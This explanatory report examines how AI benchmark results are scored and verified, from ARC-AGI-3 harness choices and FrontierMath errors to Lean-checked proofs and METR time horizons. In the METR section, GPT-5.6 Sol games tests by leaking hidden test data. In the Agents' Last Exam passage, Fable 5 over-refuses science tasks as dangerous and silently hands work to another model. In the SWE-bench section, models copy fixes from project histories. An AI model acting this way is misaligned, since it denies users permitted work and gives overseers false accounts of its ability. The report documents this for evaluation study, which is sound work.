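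The rule is weak for low scores. A system that scores 10% or less on the public tasks cannot fail by doing worse on the hidden ones, even if it gets them all wrong. GPT-4o's score fell by almost half on the hidden tasks, and it still passed. A rule based on the proportion lost would catch more of these cases, but with so few correct answers, much of the loss could be chance.

For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear whether a system that hasn't trained on the public games should score higher on those or on the hidden ones. The testing policy describes the public games as harder, so such a system should do better on the hidden set. But in June 2026, ARC Prize explained Claude Opus 4.8's scores of 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the hidden set by saying it had deliberately made the public games easier. The two statements contradict each other if they refer to the same games. Until ARC Prize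 clarifies which is correct, a model that scores ten points higher on the public games might have trained on them or might simply have had an easier test.

A close match between the two scores can also mislead, because the gap closes if the hidden tasks leak. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap over time as a possible sign of a leak.

### Two verified scores for GPT-6 Astra

The argument over Astra's score began two months earlier with a different model. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to two problems with ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages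 once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier thinking, and *compaction* summarises a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new score with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores came from different harnesses and different tasks, since Sol's 38.3% was on the public games and Opus 5's score was on the hidden ones.

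ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies, but Chollet accepted part of the complaint. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said general settings that any customer could use were acceptable if testers reported them and the cost, although different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue".

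When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the developer's own memory-management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. The table below shows four, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

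| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. With its memory features on and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort under the Standard harness. Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. There may be a good explanation, but ARC Prize runs each test only once, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference is luck.

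The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (*AGI*) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

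OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score is too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. Its table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. A footnote explained that OpenAI's harness changed two settings "to better match real-world performance", but did not mention that the other two scores came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched one. The like-for-like scores still show a remarkable eightfold increase.

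In a quotation for OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His evidence came from ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize also wrote in its own article that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

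Both scores are genuine. Someone deciding whether to buy access to Astra should care more about 99.9%, because any programmer who uses OpenAI's service can use the features behind it. The 62.7% score is better for comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's, but it needs some caution because a uniform harness can still favour some models. If a model was trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, its score drops more when the harness deletes that reasoning. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with a better harness. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took it from 30.2% to clearing every level.

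The Standard harness has not always been the same for every model, either. In June, ARC Prize rewrote its instructions after noticing that OpenAI's and Google's models were returning only an action, with no notes for themselves. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

ARC Prize promised to label each result with its harness from then on. As of late November, however, the main table in its *Results* had a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with 99.95% for Astra and 7.78% for Sol. A reader who compares those two scores makes the same mistake TNW found in the launch coverage.

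### A model that ARC Prize would not test

In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released with a requirement that it retain users' data. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, ARC Prize refused to let its hidden tasks be retained. It said it would post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

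The refusal protected later tests more than this one. Fable 5 could not have trained on tasks that reached Anthropic after its release, so its score would have been sound. But every later Anthropic model would have been tested on tasks the company already had, and ARC Prize would have had to trust Anthropic not to use them. Rival developers, which had signed zero-retention agreements, could reasonably have objected.

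A developer may have good reason to keep such data, since stored conversations help it spot misuse. OpenAI offers zero data retention for Astra to eligible customers, and says it is testing a way to strengthen safety monitoring while preserving those customers' privacy. If that works, benchmark owners would benefit too.

Fable 5 eventually received scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's table, but none on ARC-AGI-3. The table includes no explanation of how ARC Prize came to test the model or why the third score is missing. Fable 5.1, from September, also lacks an ARC-AGI-3 score. Fable 5.2, from November, has scores on all three tests, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize was evidently satisfied with the terms by then.

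A benchmark owner in this position cannot make a developer accept its terms. ARC Prize could refuse to run the test, but the only consequence for Anthropic was an empty cell in a table. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could use a retention rule to avoid one. There is no sign that Anthropic was doing so, and Fable 5 did very well on the two tests it took.

### FrontierMath's hidden mistakes

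Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, also keeps its test questions secret. Its FrontierMath benchmark has several hundred original mathematics problems, and the hardest, known as Tier 4, are at the level of professional research. A typical problem would take a specialist hours, and the hardest would take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that outputs its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong or missing.

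The one large exception to this secrecy is OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. Before the revision of June 2026, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch can therefore compare a model's scores on the two sets, a check much like ARC Prize's. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 it did not have (55%). If OpenAI had trained the model on its share, one would expect the opposite. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

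The answer key was a more serious problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. On 12 June Epoch released a second version, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed, 42% of the total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical".

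Secrecy probably made these errors harder to find. Epoch had published only twelve problems. Withholding the rest kept their answers out of training data, but it also meant that fewer mathematicians could check them for mistakes.

After the correction, models ranked in much the same order as before, so the old scores had been roughly right about which model was best at mathematics. But every score went up, presumably because the old answer key had marked some correct solutions as wrong, so the old scores had understated how close AI was to the top of the scale. In Tier 4, Epoch had to correct or remove 19 of the 50 problems. If the key had wrong answers for all 19, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%.

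The new ceiling lasted only until September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The second version has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, and a model that solves 40 of the other 41 scores 97.6%. OpenAI declared the tier saturated in its launch announcement, which quoted Epoch's Greg Burnham: "end of one era, start of another".

Saturating Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a narrower achievement than mastering research mathematics. The benchmark's problems have answers that a computer can check, such as a whole number or a matrix. A forum post called *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that human competitions with answers of this kind usually reward different skills from other mathematics. A solver can sometimes reach the right number without being able to prove it is correct.

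Epoch has since helped to build a test that requires the proof. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, a score of 3%.

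### What hidden tasks leave unproved

Keeping tasks secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but the developer can still make thousands of similar puzzles and train the model on those. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility about Opus 5's score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic had developed the model after ARC Prize published the benchmark's format. Anthropic had not explained the improvement. On Witness, another private test of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 statistically tied with Fable 5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, which suggests that its lead on ARC-AGI-3 was partly specific to that benchmark.

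ARC Prize's policy does not prohibit this kind of practice unless it targets the hidden tasks. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, and a high score is weaker evidence of that if the developer has spent months preparing the system for such games. The benchmark's owner cannot detect this preparation by comparing public and hidden scores, since both would rise.

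A score can also include work by a model other than the one named beside it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. It misclassified science questions as dangerous ones about biology or cybersecurity, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. These evaluators noticed the switch and reported the tasks Fable 5 had done alone separately from those involving both models.

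A perfect score would also be weak evidence of how well a model would do at work outside the games. ARC Prize notes that its environments have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where a model might produce something nobody had thought to put in an answer key.

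## Who confirms a result when no one owns the test?

Epoch AI can mark a FrontierMath answer because it has an answer key, though the key was wrong for a while. There is no answer key for an unsolved problem and no agreed exam for artificial general intelligence. To confirm claims in such cases, people have turned to contest officials, specialists, proof-checking software and, in one business deal, a panel named in the contract.

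### Marking an olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, falls somewhere between a benchmark and research. It has official solutions, but contestants write proofs, and a person has to decide how many points an incomplete proof deserves. Each of the six problems is worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each announced that a model had solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42, the lowest score that earned a gold medal.

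Google DeepMind gave its model's proofs to the olympiad's own coordinators, who marked them by the criteria they used for the pupils. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who marked each proof separately and then agreed on a score. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's team, objected that the official marking guidelines were not public, so nobody could claim a medal without the organisers. He had a stake in the dispute, but the marking mattered because one lost mark would have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could look for a gap in them, and any competent marker should give a complete and correct proof the full seven points.

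The coordinators could vouch for the proofs, but the organisers said that they could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power a model had used and whether a person had helped it. The models ran on their developers' computers, without the supervision that pupils have in the exam hall, so the coordinators had to take the company's word for how the model had produced the proofs.

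### What a proof checker checks

In research mathematics, the usual judge is a specialist referee who reads a paper for a journal before publication. This system depends on papers arriving slowly and being readable. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, and a referee who spent a week on each would need about fourteen years. The manuscripts may also be unreadable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the AI companies' recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

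The companies have therefore relied on Lean, the proof-checking language that Epoch's Erdős benchmark also uses. Someone writing a Lean proof first states the theorem formally, then writes the argument as code. A program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, so anyone relying on the result also has to confirm that the finished proof contains no such steps and no extra axioms.

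If all this is in order, the formal statement is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But somebody still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes greater than 2, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The impossible condition is easy to spot here, but much harder to spot in a statement that depends on hundreds of lines of definitions.

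The Riemann hypothesis got an unusually thorough check of this kind. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released what he believed was a proof, found with the company's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

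- Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
- Several proof checkers, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

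The last check addresses the possibility of a bug in Lean itself. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export, in case the original files contained malicious code.

This is about as good as verification gets. The people who build Lean have an interest in its reputation, but they did not have to trust Anthropic, and others can repeat their work because the code is public. Other people had written and vetted the formal statement, so Alpöge could not have changed it to fit his proof.

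Mathematicians can be convinced that the proof is correct even if nobody understands it. They used to check a proof by following its reasoning, so anyone who was convinced also had some idea why the theorem was true. Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper, and he has not released the 250,000 or more pages that came out of his work with Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes his warning that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

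### A certificate for a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (a "blowup"). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had found a blowup.

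OpenAI first announced its Navier–Stokes result on a call with reporters, before publishing the proof, as Stan reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026). It then released a paper and a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model reached the result about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, subject to further scrutiny.

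A reader of OpenAI's paper would naturally assume that Lean had checked the argument in it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that it had not, and used a school-level example to explain how this can happen. Take the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative there. A deliberately bad proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. That is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. When a user asked Astra to turn the bad proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, and the code compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is as wrong as it was before.

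Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's work too. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using the derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs order *m* + 5, so Lean has not checked the step as the paper states it. For another step, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code has a different bound and a different argument. They argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they do not claim it is wrong, and that the paper therefore needs the same peer review as any other.

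They also prove that no general method could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop. But nobody needs a method that works on every text, and a few specialists with enough time can compare one paper with one set of code.

Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the proof people are reading is not the one Lean certified.

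### What counts as solving the problem

People also disagree about whether OpenAI solved the right problem. The Clay Institute's official description lists four routes to the prize, two by proving that smooth flows last forever and two by showing that they can break down. The breakdown versions allow an outside force, such as stirring, to push the fluid. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents, and the successful group used a smooth outside force.

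According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave this force out of the problem because they had assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup occurs. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might offer a way to approach the problem. Some of their colleagues may now say that OpenAI used a loophole.

This resembles the dispute over the 30% pass mark in the 2014 Turing test, but Turing never set that mark, while the Clay Institute wrote down its criterion long before OpenAI attempted the problem. If the proof holds, OpenAI has solved the problem as written. The version without a force is a different problem, and more mathematicians probably care about it.

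On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not released a file of numerical data on which a key step depends, so nobody outside the team could fully check the result. Alpöge was also involved in the Riemann claim made the same day, and outsiders certified that proof within a day. His reputation was the same in both cases, so the difference in how far outsiders could confirm the results came from what he had published.

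### How the Clay Institute decides

The Clay Institute has sole authority to award its prizes, and its procedure is slow by design. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the board adopted in 2018, sets four conditions:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must have published the solution, unless the institute agrees to relax its requirements.
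- At least two years must have passed since then.
- The solution must have won general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.
- It must answer the questions in the official description of the problem.

If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. It keeps their deliberations secret for fifty years and gives no reasons for its decision. This secrecy would be a serious fault if only the institute examined the proof, but by the time the committee meets, mathematicians everywhere have had at least two years to find any mistakes, and they publish their objections.

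These rules are hard to apply to proofs checked in Lean. A journal's referees would judge OpenAI's written paper, the part Lean has not checked. The code for Alpöge's Riemann proof has passed every test, but there is no full paper for a journal to referee. The institute may relax its publishing requirements if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, which could help him.

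On 11 September the institute said the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, adds that the institute has not decided on a prize for Alpöge either. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate modern AI. The report also says people have not yet verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution as confidently as the Riemann proof.

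OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize. That may matter less than it seems, because under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute does not accept direct submissions and instead watches what mathematicians publish and accept. It can also include someone in an award for earlier work if a solution depends crucially on that work. Buckmaster has argued that the key ideas behind the forced blowup belong to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

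### What only people can check

Proof-checking software cannot determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems and later helped to build Epoch's benchmark from it, called this a misrepresentation. An "open" listing on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted his post.

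Searching old journals this well is useful, but Weil had announced a different ability. Lean would not have exposed the mistake, since it would have accepted correct proofs of all ten. A specialist refuted the claim because he knew what "open" meant on his own list. OpenAI's later work on Erdős problems has fared better. Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* credits an internal OpenAI model with a clever 2026 solution to a problem posed in 1946.

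Specialists can also check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, provided they see it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the problem requires showing that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have shown only the first. It convened a committee of five outside physicists to consider what to do with the 1,147-page proof, which it withheld in the meantime.

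On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. This is a sensible way to divide the work, since the software can check a million lines of code and a physicist can recognise whether they are about Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI chose the committee, but the committee published the Lean code, so a reader who distrusts its five physicists can ask others to check it. The written proof was still secret then, and no reason had been given.

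Nobody outside OpenAI can similarly check who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the forcing method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, some of which they had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release. It also said in its announcement that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times reports a firmer statement, that an internal investigation had confirmed Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". The investigation may have resolved the earlier doubt, but OpenAI holds the records that would show this. Checking the proof would not settle the dispute, because its validity does not depend on who had the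 idea.

### A panel written into a contract

Mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no such agreement on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though a great deal of money depended on it for several years.

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI in return for a licence to its technology and a share of its revenue. The licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have cut off its main partner by declaring that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to dispute the claim. In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms that required an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration. If the panel agreed, the revenue share would end, along with Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which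 otherwise ran until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way.

A panel like this makes sense when each party would gain from a different answer. But this one could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, and its ruling would matter mainly to the two companies that agreed to accept it. The companies' announcement did not name the panel's members or define AGI.

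The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far its technology progresses. This removed the main financial reason for asking a panel whether OpenAI had built AGI.

By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, much less depended on whether it was AGI, but the question was no easier to settle. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 was the obvious evidence in favour, but it was not enough for ARC Prize, whose definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, because the test is a set of games that measures only a few of those skills.

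Other definitions require different evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply that definition to Astra, a panel would need to compare it with people across hundreds of occupations and decide whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most wages. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could help apply that test, but profit is an odd measure of intelligence, since a company can make large profits from a narrow product or lose money on a highly intelligent one.

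Three panels that each used a different one of these definitions could agree about everything Astra had done and still reach different verdicts. A panel with no definition would have to choose one, and that choice could decide the result before the panel looked at any evidence. Anyone who preferred another definition could then reject the verdict without disputing any of the test scores.

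## Why can two evaluators reach different results on the same model?

Evaluators can also disagree about how to score the same attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the longest programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half the time: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differed only in how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

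Evaluators make many choices that can change their results. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to nearly 100%. The choice of which models to include can also matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its progress had sped up 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 times because it counted unreleased models.

### Turning test results into hours

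METR's estimates for Sol are *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

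P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A model's time horizon is an average over different tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon may consistently fail some two-hour tasks and reliably complete others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

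The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. Its testers are skilled, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for real experts. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of testers is also small and biased. If people who knew the work were five times faster, Sol's 11 hours would shrink to a little over two, even though the model's performance was the same.

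### Does cheating count?

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

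| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for copying an answer, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts, which seems neutral, left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding the exploit. That skill is real, and worrying if the concern is hacking, but the tasks were meant to measure a different one.

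The rule also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

A second evaluator using METR's usual rule might still get a different result. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. METR searches for cheating with software and by hand, then has several people review the suspicious attempts. Another team might miss some of those attempts or judge them differently.

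METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That seems a reasonable judgment, but the other scores came from OpenAI, and the trend is the least reliable guide when a model departs from it, which is when an outside test would be most useful.

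### How often must the model succeed?

In December 2025 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, then the longest it had recorded. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that 27 minutes was about the same as for older models. Two evaluators with the same data could therefore have disagreed about whether the model had set a record or made no progress, depending on which success rate they used.

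Under this formula, the time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 10.7 times shorter than its 50% horizon, which makes *b* about 0.58. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a time horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because METR did not design its tasks to measure such high success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

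The right success rate to require depends on what happens when the model fails. A company that wants a model to run its payroll needs far better than 80%, but a criminal who can try to break into a thousand computers without getting caught may be satisfied with 1%. Someone assessing danger may therefore care about tasks the model usually fails, even though a customer would rightly ignore its occasional successes.

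### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public projects. A model edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after people reviewed tasks from an earlier version and removed faulty ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a model often failed and found that 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, according to Useful Machines, a technology site. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular function names that the instructions did not mention, and in another 18.8% they checked for unrelated features, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular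 SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated*.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with, where faults are likely to be more common than in the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those, the maximum score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

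Some models may have passed faulty problems by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that its own models and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce the exact fixes for some problems, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data. Memorised answers raise a score and faulty tests lower it, and an evaluator cannot determine the size of either effect from the score alone.

An audit of failed problems also can't find tests that are too lenient. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers of the software projects to review changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and it reports in its *Notes* that they would have rejected about half. A maintainer may reject working code because it is badly written or does not fit the project. So an evaluator who uses automated tests and one who asks maintainers can disagree on about half of the changes that pass the tests.

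OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. By July it had audited that test too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. NeuronFeed reports that the estimate covers the 731 public tasks, which puts the number of broken ones at about 220. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

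Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, measured how much this copying mattered. By its count, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor hid the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. If Cursor and OpenAI used the same tasks, even the lower score is above the 70% expected if every task OpenAI called broken were impossible. Some of those tasks must then be passable, by luck, by memory or because the fault still lets some correct solutions pass.

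OpenAI was auditing tests on which its own models competed. It had also created SWE-bench Verified, and it uses coding evaluations to help decide whether its models have crossed its safety thresholds. A developer whose models have stopped improving on a test has a reason to blame the test. But the faults also affected OpenAI's rivals, and OpenAI had to retract its own recommendation within months. Other people can also check some of its findings by reading the public tasks and seeing whether the tests demand something the instructions leave out.

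### When the test runs out of hard tasks

To locate the limit of a model's ability, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks is unreliable.

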